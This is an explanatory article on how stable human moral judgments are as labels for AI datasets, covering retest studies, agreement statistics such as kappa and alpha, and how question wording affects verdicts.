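# How reliable are moral judgments as labels? Rewording, response format and retesting

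## What is a moral label, and what makes one reliable?

A moral label is a recorded verdict on a case, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", that developers use to train or test an AI system. The verdicts usually come from paid online workers or users of a discussion site, who read a short description of the case and answer a question about it. Psychologists collect similar answers to study moral thinking, and their experiments provide most of the evidence on how stable such answers are. A label is reliable to the extent that it would stay the same if it were collected again from the same person on another day, with slightly different wording, or from another person given the same instructions.

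### From a case to a stored label

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) presents ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing what language models know about common moral judgments. One act it counts as morally wrong is "I broke into a building." For the short commonsense cases, a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, writes two similar texts of a sentence or two. In one, a first-person narrator does something clearly wrong, and in the other, the narrator does something that is not clearly wrong. Five other workers then label each text "wrong" or "not wrong", and the researchers keep the text with its label only if at least four of them agree.

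A different choice at any step could have produced a different label. The vignette (the short description of the case) leaves out why the narrator broke in. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a firefighter who breaks in to save someone does nothing wrong, and they assume ordinary circumstances unless otherwise specified. If the vignette had included a clause about a fire, the workers would probably have answered the other way.

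A moral label also depends on the question workers are asked. In ETHICS, they judge whether the narrator clearly should not have acted that way. *Moral Judgments*, Malle's (2021) review of the psychological research, lists many other questions that researchers have treated as measures of moral judgment: how bad an act is, whether it is wrong, whether it is permissible, and how much blame the agent deserves. According to Malle, "wrong" typically describes an intentional act that breaks a moral norm, while blame applies to a person and depends on what she caused, intended and could have prevented. A worker might call the break-in wrong and still put little blame on a narrator who was looking for shelter on a freezing night.

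The answer format also affects what a label can express. ETHICS has two labels, and because the writers supplied acts that were "not clearly wrong", the second label covers doubtful acts as well as harmless ones. A scale leaves more room for hesitation, and so do the verdicts on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers who was at fault. Commenters on the forum, which is the source of ETHICS's longer cases, can blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. The number of categories affects how consistent labels look. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people sorted 100 pieces of machine-written advice into these five verdicts and agreed on 66.1%. They agreed on 88.7% when the verdicts were merged into two groups, according to whether the advice put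 any fault on the narrator.

The last step is to combine several answers into one label. Suppose three of five workers call the break-in wrong. The ETHICS rule would drop the case. A majority vote, which *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) uses to settle disagreements among three annotators, would label it "wrong", with nothing to distinguish it from a unanimous case. Other projects use graded labels. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) starts from 251,334 judgments of everyday situations, each by a single annotator. It combines the annotator's moral score with an agreement score to grade how typical an act is of a category such as harm or cheating. Asking annotators to reconsider their answers also changes some labels. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), annotators rated acceptability on a five-point scale and had to reconfirm their rating whenever a model's differed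 by a point or more. They changed 366 of 5,284 ratings (6.9%). This share is small, but the model's disagreement determined which ratings were reconsidered.

Developers use the finished labels to train classifiers and reward models, and researchers use them to score language models. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) trains classifiers on crowdworkers' labels of game scenes, discards the records on which the workers reached no consensus, and uses the classifiers' output to steer game-playing agents away from ethical violations. A reward model is a network that gives a text a single score, which guides the training of a language model. According to *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), reward models are usually trained on comparisons in which annotators mark the better of two responses. Most benchmarks in machine ethics ask a model to predict the label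 for a short vignette, as De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) note in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. If the benchmark's labels contain noise, even a perfect predictor will score below 100%, and this limit is called the noise ceiling.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is whether a label would come out the same again, while validity is whether it is the judgment the developers wanted and whether that judgment is right. A rater who answers "wrong" to everything produces perfectly repeatable labels, but they are useless because they don't distinguish wrong acts from acceptable ones.

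It is hard to check whether a label captures the intended judgment when nobody has written down what that judgment was. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) surveyed 92 papers on morality in language technology and found that 61 do not define the moral terms they use. They also point to the gap between "is" and "ought", meaning that an act does not become justified because many people think it is. Agreement among five workers about the break-in therefore doesn't establish that their verdict is right.

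Reliability does bear on correctness, in one direction. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, observe that two incompatible verdicts on the same act in the same circumstances cannot both be correct. Someone who calls the break-in wrong on Monday and not wrong on Friday has therefore erred at least once, while someone who repeats the same verdict may have erred both times. (The change may also be an improvement, if the person has thought of a good reason in between.)

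A language model's moral judgments can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a small model to argue about moral dilemmas, with the model itself judging which arguments were better. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases, and afterwards in 6.6%. Over the same training, its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, though the drop is modest and fables are only one test.

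### What a repeated answer can show

Researchers measure reliability by repeating something, and the kind of reliability depends on what they repeat. Test-retest reliability is how closely the same people's answers to the same items match on two occasions, as when a worker labels the break-in today and again next week. Inter-item consistency is how closely one person's answers to parallel or differently worded items agree, such as "I broke into a building" and "I forced my way into a building". Inter-rater agreement is how closely different people's labels for the same item match. High values on one do not guarantee high values on another, because two people can each give the same verdict every week and still disagree with each other.

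AI datasets mostly come with the last of these measures. Inel, Draws and Aroyo (2023), in *Collect, Measure, Repeat*, describe data collection for AI as typically a one-off, and a single round of labelling cannot show whether the same workers would give the same labels again.

A simple model lies behind most reliability figures:

observed answer = stable judgment + error

Take a seven-point scale on which 7 means "definitely should not do it". A person whose stable judgment of the break-in is 6 might answer 6 today, 7 tomorrow and 5 when distracted. The model assumes that the errors average out to zero over many repetitions and have nothing to do with the judgment itself. The variance (a measure of spread) of the observed answers is then the variance of the stable judgments plus the variance of the errors, and reliability is the stable share:

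reliability = variance of stable judgments / variance of observed answers

If the errors on two occasions are independent and equally large, the correlation between the two sets of answers estimates this ratio. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report that specialists in psychological measurement often accept a correlation above 0.70 as adequate, but that this threshold is only a convention. Under the model, a correlation of 0.70 means that 30% of the variance in one round of answers is error. However, a correlation can miss some changes. If every participant answers exactly one point more harshly the second time, the correlation is 1 even though every answer has changed.

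For yes-or-no questions, the stable judgment is easier to treat as a probability of giving a particular answer. Someone who would call the break-in wrong nine times in ten gives the same answer on two independent occasions with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so about one pair of answers in five will conflict without any change of mind. The model's stable part also combines what most people think of the case with the rater's own lasting outlook, and separating the two requires repeated answers from several people. Nor can the model represent ambivalence, so it counts the wavering of someone who is torn as error.

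### Measuring agreement between raters

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand but doesn't correct for chance agreement, which matters a great deal when there are only two labels. If five workers chose labels by flipping coins, at least four would agree on 37.5% of the items on average. A four-to-one split is also weaker agreement than it sounds, because only six of the ten possible pairs of workers agree.

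Cohen's kappa corrects for luck between two raters. Write Po for the observed agreement and Pe for the agreement expected if each rater kept to the same overall rate of "wrong" and "not wrong" but handed the labels out at random. Then

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Suppose two raters label 100 short cases, nearly all of them plain misdeeds:

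| | Rater B: wrong | Rater B: not wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: wrong | 89 | 5 | 94 |
| Rater A: not wrong | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 89 + 1 = 90 cases, so Po is 0.90. Each says "wrong" 94% of the time, so by chance both would say "wrong" on 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 of the cases and both "not wrong" on 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. Pe is the sum of these, 0.8872, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or about 0.11. If the 90 agreements were split evenly, with 45 cases where both say "wrong" and 45 where both say "not wrong", Pe would be 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

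Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox, but the low kappa is informative. At least one rater found the act acceptable in 11 of the 100 cases, but both did in only one. A developer who wanted a model to learn which acts are acceptable exceptions would get very little from these labels, despite the 90% agreement. Still, when most labels are the same, a low kappa is weak evidence that the raters were careless. In an extreme case from Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, two reviewers checked whether 100 rewritten dilemmas had changed as intended. One answered yes to all 100 and the other to 98. Agreement was 98%, but kappa was exactly 0 because the agreement expected by chance was also 98%.

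Raw agreement and kappa are easier to interpret together. In *Moral Safety in LLMs*, pairs of annotators chose the better action in 100 everyday dilemmas. In one set of decisions, they agreed on 65% to 68% of the dilemmas, with kappas of 0.30 to 0.36. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 0.50, which means the two answers were used roughly equally often. Lopsided labels therefore cannot explain the kappas, which reflect real disagreement on about a third of the dilemmas.

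Krippendorff's alpha applies the same correction to disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the 100 cases in the table, alpha is 0.12, almost the same as kappa. Inel and colleagues explain that alpha can handle more than two raters, items that some raters skipped, and scales as well as categories. On a scale, the researcher chooses how to measure the distance between ratings. With squared distances, a 6 against a 7 adds 1 to the disagreement and a 1 against a 7 adds 36, whereas a plain count of matches would treat both pairs as equal disagreements. By the usual rules of thumb, an alpha above 0.8 is strong and one near 0.6 is acceptable, but a developer cannot tell from alpha alone why agreement is low. Inel and colleagues warn that a low value can come from a subjective task as easily as from bad instructions or unsuitable raters.

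### The sacrificial dilemma

Much of the psychological evidence on moral judgments comes from sacrificial dilemmas, in which an agent must sacrifice something valuable to save something else of value, usually one life for several. In the classic trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and the only way to save them is to hit a switch that diverts it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge version, the agent can stop the trolley only by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong used six such dilemmas, matched in length and structure. They asked whether the agent should carry out the act, on a scale from 1 ("Definitely should do it") to 7 ("Definitely should not do it"), with "Neither" at the midpoint.

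These cases suit experiments because researchers can vary the act or the question while keeping the numbers of dead and saved fixed. Malle reports that 65% of the participants in one experiment called hitting the switch permissible. In a second group, 49% called it morally wrong, compared with the roughly 35% expected if "morally wrong" were the opposite of "permissible". The second group also learned what the agent had decided, so the wording was not the only difference between the groups.

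It is less certain how far such results carry over to the labels in AI datasets. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong raise the possibility that verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas are less stable than most, since the cases deliberately set moral concerns against each other. ETHICS, by contrast, excludes ambiguous dilemmas from its main set by design. A worker who wavers over the trolley problem may have no trouble judging the break-in.

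## How often do people change their verdict when asked again?

When people judge the same sacrificial dilemma again a week later, about one verdict in seven moves to the opposite side of the scale. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong obtained this figure from 288 people, nearly all British, recruited through Prolific, an online pool of research participants. Each person rated six dilemmas on a seven-point scale, then rated them again in the same order 6 to 8 days later. The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions so fewer people would recognise the cases, and excluded anyone who failed an attention check. In the results below, a shift is any change of rating, and a reversal is a shift that crosses the midpoint of the scale.

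| Dilemma | Act in question | Correlation | Shifts | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | Make a noise that turns a shark from five swimmers towards one | 0.62 | 55% | 16% |
| Gas | Push a switch that sends poisonous gas to one worker instead of five | 0.55 | 56% | 20% |
| Footbridge | Push a man off a bridge to stop a runaway railway car | 0.72 | 48% | 10% |
| Transplant | Kill a healthy patient and give the organs to five others | 0.61 | 30% | 8% |
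| Expedition | Cut a fellow hostage's throat so that the other hostages can escape | 0.66 | 55% | 16% |
| Baby | Smother a crying baby so that soldiers do not find the group | 0.74 | 51% | 12% |
| Average | | 0.66 | 49% | 14% |

The average shift was 1.93 points, and the average reversal was 3.56 points, more than half the length of the scale. Another 5% of ratings moved onto the midpoint, "Neither", and 6% moved off it. That leaves 24% of ratings that became stronger or weaker without changing sides, so about half of the shifts would not have changed a yes-or-no label. Growing confidence doesn't explain these milder changes, because only 45% of them moved towards the end of the scale.

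The transplant case had the steadiest verdicts but a below-average retest correlation, probably because most participants condemned the surgeon. A retest correlation compares the error in people's answers with the spread of opinion between them, so when nearly everyone gives the same answer, a few large changes of mind can lower it. Kappa has a similar problem when nearly all the labels are the same. The share of reversals is therefore more useful to a developer who stores verdicts.

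The reversals came from many people. 46% of participants reversed none of their six verdicts, which is close to the 41% or so expected if everyone had been equally likely to reverse their verdict on a given dilemma, at the rates in the table. The 5% who reversed three or four verdicts produced only about a fifth of all the reversals, so removing the least consistent raters from a project would leave most of the instability.

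### Did people change their minds for reasons?

To see how often people had reversed a verdict for a good reason, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the participants back after another 6 to 8 days, and 241 of them completed a third session and passed its attention check. Between the second and third sessions, 43% of ratings shifted and 12% reversed, and the average correlation was 0.74. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren, 2020), an earlier analysis of these data, reports a correlation of 0.67 between the first two sessions for the same 241 people. The increase from 0.67 to 0.74 therefore isn't explained by less consistent participants dropping out. People may have remembered their answers by the third session, or settled on a view by repeating it.

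A participant who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing it again between the second and third. If people had changed their minds for good reasons, most of the changes should have lasted. The finding is good evidence against the idea that most reversals were lasting changes of mind, but it doesn't show what they were instead.

Even if nobody's outlook changes, people who reverse their verdict once can be much more likely to reverse again than people who did not. Suppose that each person has a fixed probability of answering "should" to a given dilemma every time, ignoring the midpoint. Half of the people who reverse at the second session will then reverse again at the third. Their first two answers differ, and either order is equally likely, so the third answer matches the second half the time. If 14% of verdicts reverse in each interval,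 7 of the 14 points in the second interval come from people who are reversing again. The other 7 points come from the 86% who had not reversed before, a rate of about 8%.

Two different accounts of the participants would produce these percentages. Everyone might have a clear view but give an uncharacteristic answer about 8% of the time, or 28% of people might be completely torn and answer as if by flipping a coin, while the rest never waver. Repeated changes fit both accounts, because a settled person who slips and then returns to their usual answer has changed twice. Both accounts also imply an odds ratio of about 11, well above the observed 5. Some reversals may therefore have lasted, although the comparison is rough because the study's statistical model also allowed for differences between people and dilemmas.

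Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also checked whether reflective people changed their verdicts more often. They measured openness to opposing evidence, enjoyment of hard thinking, and success on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. None of these scores predicted shifts. Enjoyment of thinking was weakly associated with more reversals, and higher puzzle scores with fewer. These results rule out little, partly because the five-item scale for enjoyment of thinking had poor internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha of 0.47). A reflective person may also have worked out a firm view before the study began, or may find weighty reasons on both sides of smothering the baby and remain unsure.

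Nearly half of the participants (46.5%) told the researchers that they had thought about a scenario outside the study or discussed one with other people, and 16.2% said that they had changed their mind as a result. Those who reported a change of mind and had also shifted a rating accounted for 16.7% of the shifts and 18.8% of the reversals between the first two sessions. Both figures are close to the group's share of the sample, so people who reported a change of mind were hardly less stable than everyone else. Participants may not have noticed or remembered every change of mind, but deliberate revision seems to account for only a minority of reversals. The rest could come from inattention, passing moods or real ambivalence.

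### Retests of moral questionnaires

Rehren tested whether verdicts on sacrificial dilemmas are unusually unstable by comparing them with answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how strongly people endorse concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Half of its 30 items are general statements, such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed."

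Graham and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 123 students twice, on average 37 days apart, and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 for the five concerns. Curry and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 137 older adults twice, a month apart, and found correlations between 0.46 and 0.75. The correlation for fairness was 0.68 in the first study and 0.46 in the second, despite the similar delay. Reliability therefore depends on who takes a test as well as on its questions. Curry and colleagues' own questionnaire, which covers seven kinds of cooperation, produced higher correlations in the same adults, between 0.66 and 0.87.

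These correlations describe scores averaged over several items. Hatemi, Crabtree and Smith published the raw answers of 127 people who completed the questionnaire three times, and Rehren used them to examine single statements. Over the first interval, about two and a half years, 44% to 51% of answers shifted and 13% to 20% reversed, depending on the moral concern. Over the second, about a year, 34% to 45% shifted and 10% to 15% reversed. For the dilemmas, 49% of answers shifted and 14% reversed after one week, which is within or close to these ranges.

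Answers reversed at similar rates over one week and over two and a half years, which suggests that most of the instability is already present after a few days. If gradual changes of outlook caused most of it, far more answers should have reversed over the longer interval. The comparison is loose because the studies used different items, rating scales and samples. The rates were lower over the shorter interval, but that doesn't prove that people's views drift with time. Practice could explain part of the difference, since the dilemma ratings changed less between the second and third sessions than between the first and second, even though the delay was the same.

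### Why averages are steadier than single verdicts

Helzer and colleagues (2017) draw a more reassuring conclusion in *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?*, which examines how consistently people make utilitarian judgments in moral dilemmas, meaning that they accept a sacrifice that saves more lives. In the first study, 122 participants gave yes-or-no verdicts on five sacrificial dilemmas and judged them again at least eight days later. Participants' average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66. In two further studies, 130 and 327 participants made 32 judgments across eight contexts known to affect how readily people endorse utilitarian choices. Participants largely kept their position relative to one another, and the researchers describe the consistency of the combined judgments as near-perfect.

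Averages are steadier because errors in different verdicts partly cancel out. Divide the variance in people's ratings of a dilemma into three parts. G is the variance in their general leaning across all the dilemmas, C is the variance in their stable views on that particular case, and E is the variance of errors that differ from one occasion to the next. The retest correlation for a single dilemma is then

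r = (G + C) / (G + C + E)

Averaging over k dilemmas leaves the general leaning intact but divides the other two parts by k, provided that they are independent from case to case:

r = (G + C/k) / (G + C/k + E/k)

Suppose E is 0.34 and G and C are each 0.33. A single verdict then has a retest correlation of 0.66, and the average of six verdicts has a retest correlation of 0.87. The gain depends on how much the verdicts have in common. If the whole stable part were general leaning, the correlation for the average would reach 0.92, and if none of it were, the correlation would stay at 0.66. Averaging cannot remove an error that affects every answer in a session, such as a bad mood that makes someone harsher.

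The two values of 0.66 are therefore not directly comparable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong treat theirs as a replication of the earlier result, but it is the typical correlation for a single dilemma, whereas the value from Helzer and colleagues is for an average of five. Under the formula, a correlation of 0.66 for an average of five implies a correlation between 0.28 and 0.66 for a single answer. It would be 0.28 if the answers shared only a general leaning.

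Both results can be true of the same people. Someone who accepts more sacrifices than most people will probably still do so next week, even after reversing one or two verdicts. This consistency matters to a psychologist measuring a person's utilitarian leaning. But a dataset stores the verdict on the gas or the transplant as the label for that case, and the same person's answers to other dilemmas can't cancel the error in that label.

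### Ten sessions of choosing between patients

It takes ten or twenty answers to the same question, rather than two or three, to tell whether a person slips occasionally or wavers constantly. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Surveys that collect moral preferences for AI systems often use paired choices like this one, and almost always present each choice to a person only once. Researchers have also retested some hate-speech annotators.

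Participants attended up to ten sessions over two weeks and judged 60 pairs of patients in each. In Study Two, the descriptions gave each patient's expected years of life gained, number of elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours after the transplant and level of obesity. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, so anyone who attended all ten sessions judged each of those pairs 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and shuffled the order of the features to make the repeats harder to notice.

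For each repeated pair, a participant's stability is the share of their choices that went to the patient they picked more often. A person who picks the same patient 8 times out of 10 is 80% stable. The lowest possible value is 50%, because one of the two patients must receive at least half of the choices.

Among the 52 participants analyzed in Study Two, average stability was between 99.0% and 99.6% on the three uncontroversial pairs. In one of these, a patient who would gain 20 years and had two elderly dependents competed with one who would gain 5 years and had none. On the three controversial pairs, stability was between 85.8% and 87.9%. In one of those, the first patient would gain 25 years, had waited 5 years and would work 10 hours a week, while the second would gain 20 years, had waited 7 and would work 30 hours a week. Study One used simpler descriptions, and its analysis included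 only 19 participants. Stability was 89.7% on its one truly controversial pair.

Haste does not seem to be the main reason people changed their verdicts. Average stability in Study Two was 93.1% over all repeated comparisons and 92.1% over those that took at least nine seconds. On the controversial pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, these answers averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual ones.

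Close calls are a more likely cause. Boerstler and colleagues used each participant's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were. On the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when the gap was wider (a correlation of 0.43). This correlation may be partly an artifact, because the choices used to estimate the weights included those on the repeated pairs. But the slower answers and the near-perfect stability on easy pairs also suggest that close calls are the cause. Participants might also consider the two patients equally deserving and be content with either choice. In a later kidney study, Keswani and colleagues examined what such inconsistency means.

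Because only six pairs were repeated in every session, the researchers also trained a statistical model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all 5.76 million possible pairs in Study Two. Predictions from different sessions of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs on average. The figure was 88.6% for models trained on simulated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, so a good part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to so few choices. Predictions for different people matched on 73.4% of pairs, only about six points less than for the same person. This gap probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while the models of the same person were trained on one session each.

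### From departures to disagreements

A stability of 86% means that a participant departs from the usual choice 14% of the time. It does not mean that 14% of answers would change between two occasions. Two answers conflict when exactly one of them is a departure, and either of them can be. For a person with stability s, the chance that two independent answers conflict is

d = 2s(1 − s)

With s at 0.86, d is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. This would be the average rate of conflict if every participant were 86% stable, but stability varies a lot between participants. On the 85.8% pair, 20 participants always made the same choice, while four split their answers almost evenly. Such differences lower the average rate of conflict. For example, two participants with stabilities of 100% and 72% have an average stability of 86%. The first never gives conflicting answers and the second does so 40% of the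 time, so their average rate of conflict is 20%.

In general, if m is the mean stability and v is its variance across people, the average rate of conflict is

d = 2[m(1 − m) − v]

This formula still includes pairs in which an answer is compared with itself. Multiplying the result by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of answers per person, corrects for this. The last column of the table uses n = 20, the number of answers from a participant who finished every session. The correction is slightly larger for participants who gave fewer answers.

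| Controversial pair, Study Two | Mean stability | Standard deviation | Conflict if everyone were equally stable | Conflict allowing for differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 85.8% | 14.1% | 24% | 21% |
| Second | 86.4% | 14.4% | 24% | 20% |
| Third | 87.9% | 14.5% | 21% | 18% |

About 20% of answers to these pairs would therefore change between two occasions. This estimate applies to any two of a participant's answers picked at random. Answers given close together may conflict less often, because people can remember an earlier choice and repeat it. *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments* (Faiciuc, 2025) offers some evidence that earlier answers can affect later ones. It describes an experiment that repeated the footbridge dilemma while raising and lowering the number of lives saved. Most of the 179 participants remained consistent, but 24.6% either changed their verdict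 at some threshold or showed hysteresis, meaning that their verdict at a given number depended on whether the number had been rising or falling. Changing a verdict at a threshold can be reasonable, so the share of participants whose earlier answers actually affected later ones may be much smaller.

The figure of about 14% in the kidney study is the rate at which people departed from their usual choice, whereas the similar figure in the dilemma study is the rate of reversals between two sessions. After conversion to reversals, the rate is about 20% for the controversial kidney pairs and 14% for the dilemmas. Part of this gap arises because participants could answer "Neither" to the dilemmas. If the 11% of ratings that moved onto or off this midpoint had been forced to one side at random, about half would have become reversals, bringing the total close to 20% as well.

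For the uncontroversial pairs, the same calculation gives a conflict rate below 2%. If other moral judgments follow this pattern, a single answer about the break-in is a much more reliable label than a single answer about a close call between two patients. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls also reveal the most about where a person draws the line. A developer who drops them to get cleaner labels loses the examples most useful for teaching a model that line.

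## Does it matter whether the question says wrong, forbidden or permissible?

Replacing one moral term with another usually moves average ratings only a little, but some terms that look interchangeable change the question. The oldest evidence that near-synonyms can produce different answers comes from opinion polls. In 1940, the pollster Elmo Roper asked some Americans whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should allow them. In Rugg's 1941 report of the results, cited in *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 54% of the first group wanted to forbid the speeches, but 75% of the second group did not want to allow them. Survey researchers call this difference the forbid-allow asymmetry.

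75% of one group said no to allowing the speeches, and 46% of the other said no to forbidding them. If the two groups held the same opinions, at least 21% of people would have said no to both questions.

Americans had become far more tolerant by the time Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment, once in 1974 and twice in 1976. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011) of their work, nearly 80% opposed forbidding the speeches, but only about 55% favoured allowing them. So about 20% would forbid them and 45% would not allow them, a gap at least as wide as in 1940. On either question, hostility to the speeches had fallen by 30 points or more since 1940. But comparing the 54% from the "forbid" question in 1940 with the 45% from the "allow" question in the 1970s would show a fall of only 9 points.

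Schuman and Presser found a similar asymmetry for cigarette advertising on television. But when they replaced "abortion" with "ending a pregnancy", the answers stayed the same, so a change of words doesn't always matter. Holleman's (1999) meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research*, covers the forbid-allow research since 1940. The asymmetry held across questions and experiments, and Holleman describes the average effect as quite large. But its size varied enormously and depended partly on how complex the issue was, so a developer can't convert "forbid" answers into "allow" answers by adding a fixed correction.

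### Why people say no to both questions

Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. If so, the verb changes what people consider and may also change their judgment.

Hippler and Schwarz (1986), in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, attribute the asymmetry to indifferent people. Someone who doesn't care about the speeches wants neither to ban nor to endorse them, so she says no to both proposals. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation. On this account, her opinion is the same under both wordings, but her "no" counts as tolerating the speeches when the question says "forbid" and as opposing them when it says "allow".

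Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, investigated whether the verb affects the attitude people call to mind or only how they turn it into an answer. Her later article, *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (2006), concludes that people hold similar attitudes under both wordings but express them differently, and that the two questions are equally valid. Part of the reason for the difference, and the leading explanation before her work, is that "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" both sound too extreme to people with moderate views. Holleman's ten experiments on what the answers mean showed that answers to "allow" questions also have less definite meanings, which makes those questions a less uniform measure of the attitude. For example, a person who says no to allowing the speeches might want a ban or might only be withholding approval.

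Wording can still change an opinion when people have arguments to weigh. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments with 655 participants, who read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecuing in public places. Participants' attitudes changed more when the question was about forbidding these things than when it was about allowing them. Annotators who judge a short vignette rarely see arguments from both sides, so Holleman's account is probably the better guide to most moral labels.

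### Swapping one adjective for another

O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) tested whether moral adjectives have similar effects. They analyzed answers from 740 American users of Mechanical Turk, each of whom read 15 vignettes. After each vignette, participants rated their agreement with a statement such as "turning the train was wrong" on a nine-point scale. A rating of 5 meant neither agreement nor disagreement, and higher ratings meant stronger disapproval. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of four adjectives, with or without "morally" in front of it, for all 15 vignettes.

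| Average rating | Wrong | Inappropriate | Forbidden | Blameworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 vignettes | 5.81 | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.45 |
| Victimless taboo acts, such as incest between siblings | 6.17 | 6.31 | 6.17 | 5.60 |
| Sloppy eating of unconventional food | 4.00 | 4.10 | 3.41 | 3.42 |

Across all the vignettes, the widest gap between adjectives was 0.36 points. The order of the trolley cases mattered much more, changing their average rating by 1.17 points. When the researchers analyzed each type of vignette separately, the adjective made a significant difference for the victimless acts and the sloppy eating, but not for deceit, drunk driving, or harm and offence, although the study was large enough to detect small effects.

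For both the victimless acts and the sloppy eating, the averages for all four adjectives fell on the same side of the midpoint. O'Hara and colleagues conclude that wording changed the strength of people's judgments but not whether they found the acts acceptable. That conclusion rests on averages, which can stay on one side of the midpoint while many individual verdicts cross it. The reported standard errors imply that participants' average ratings of the victimless acts had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If these ratings followed a bell curve, about 70% of participants would have been above the midpoint with "wrong" and about 61% with "blameworthy". This estimate is rough, since ratings of taboo acts may well bunch at the ends of the scale, but it suggests that a half-point difference could change about one yes-or-no label in ten.

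Despite the researchers' summary, adding "morally" moved one average across the midpoint. For a vignette about someone eating sloppily in public, the average rating was 5.52 without the word and 4.44 with it, probably because "wrong" and "inappropriate" can also describe bad manners, and "morally" excludes that reading. When the person ate sloppily in private, where manners matter less, the word lowered the average only from 2.66 to 2.31.

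### Putting every term to the same people

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, asked each of 660 participants to judge the same dilemmas with six terms, because people who see only one term have no reason to think about how it differs from the others. (The earlier study varied the term only between participants, although Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal describe it as assigning each participant a random term for each dilemma.) In each dilemma, an agent could commit a fairly small transgression to prevent a greater harm. Participants rated whether the act was wrong, blameworthy, impermissible or unacceptable, whether the agent should do it, and whether it was the best action. The researchers coded all the answers on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning stronger condemnation.

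Ratings were significantly harsher for "should" and "best action" than for the other four terms. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these two terms draw attention to the utilitarian side of the act, and that people condemn it to avoid seeming cold. A simpler explanation is that a participant who considers the act acceptable but optional can deny both that it is wrong and that the agent should do it. The second answer counts as harsher on the researchers' scale, even though she has no objection to the act.

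The difference between terms was also less robust than the significance tests suggest. In the analysis that grouped ratings by participant, adding the term to the statistical model improved its fit by 25 chi-square points, while adding the act's legal status improved it by 955. In the analysis that grouped ratings by dilemma, adding the term did not significantly improve the fit. Malle lists the study among those that found no differences in average ratings between terms, which overlooks the paper's result for "should".

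The effect of legal status was much clearer. Each participant saw three versions of a dilemma. The average rating was 3.35 when the act was explicitly legal, 3.90 when the law was not mentioned and 4.37 when the act carried a four-year prison sentence. The law affected ratings for all six terms, although the researchers had expected it to affect terms such as "impermissible" but not judgments of right and wrong, which they regarded as purely moral. It explained 3.1% of the variance for "impermissible" and between 1.5% and 1.8% for the others. The larger effect for "impermissible" is plausible, since people often use "permissible" to talk about rules, but it did not appear in the analysis grouped by dilemma.

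### One judgment or two questions?

Two terms can get different average ratings and still measure the same judgment, just as two thermometers can differ by a constant five degrees and still measure the same temperature. A better test is whether the same facts change both answers. If a harmful outcome makes people harsher by the same amount whether the question says "wrong" or "blameworthy", the two terms may be measuring one judgment on different scales. If the outcome changes only one of the answers, they are measuring different things.

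Survey researchers often make a similar assumption, which Schuman and Presser call "form-resistant correlation". They expect a change of wording to alter the overall percentages but not the differences between groups of respondents. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, judge this assumption often reasonable but not always correct. They also point out that comparing two forms of an opinion question seldom shows which is better, because there is no independent record of the respondent's true opinion.

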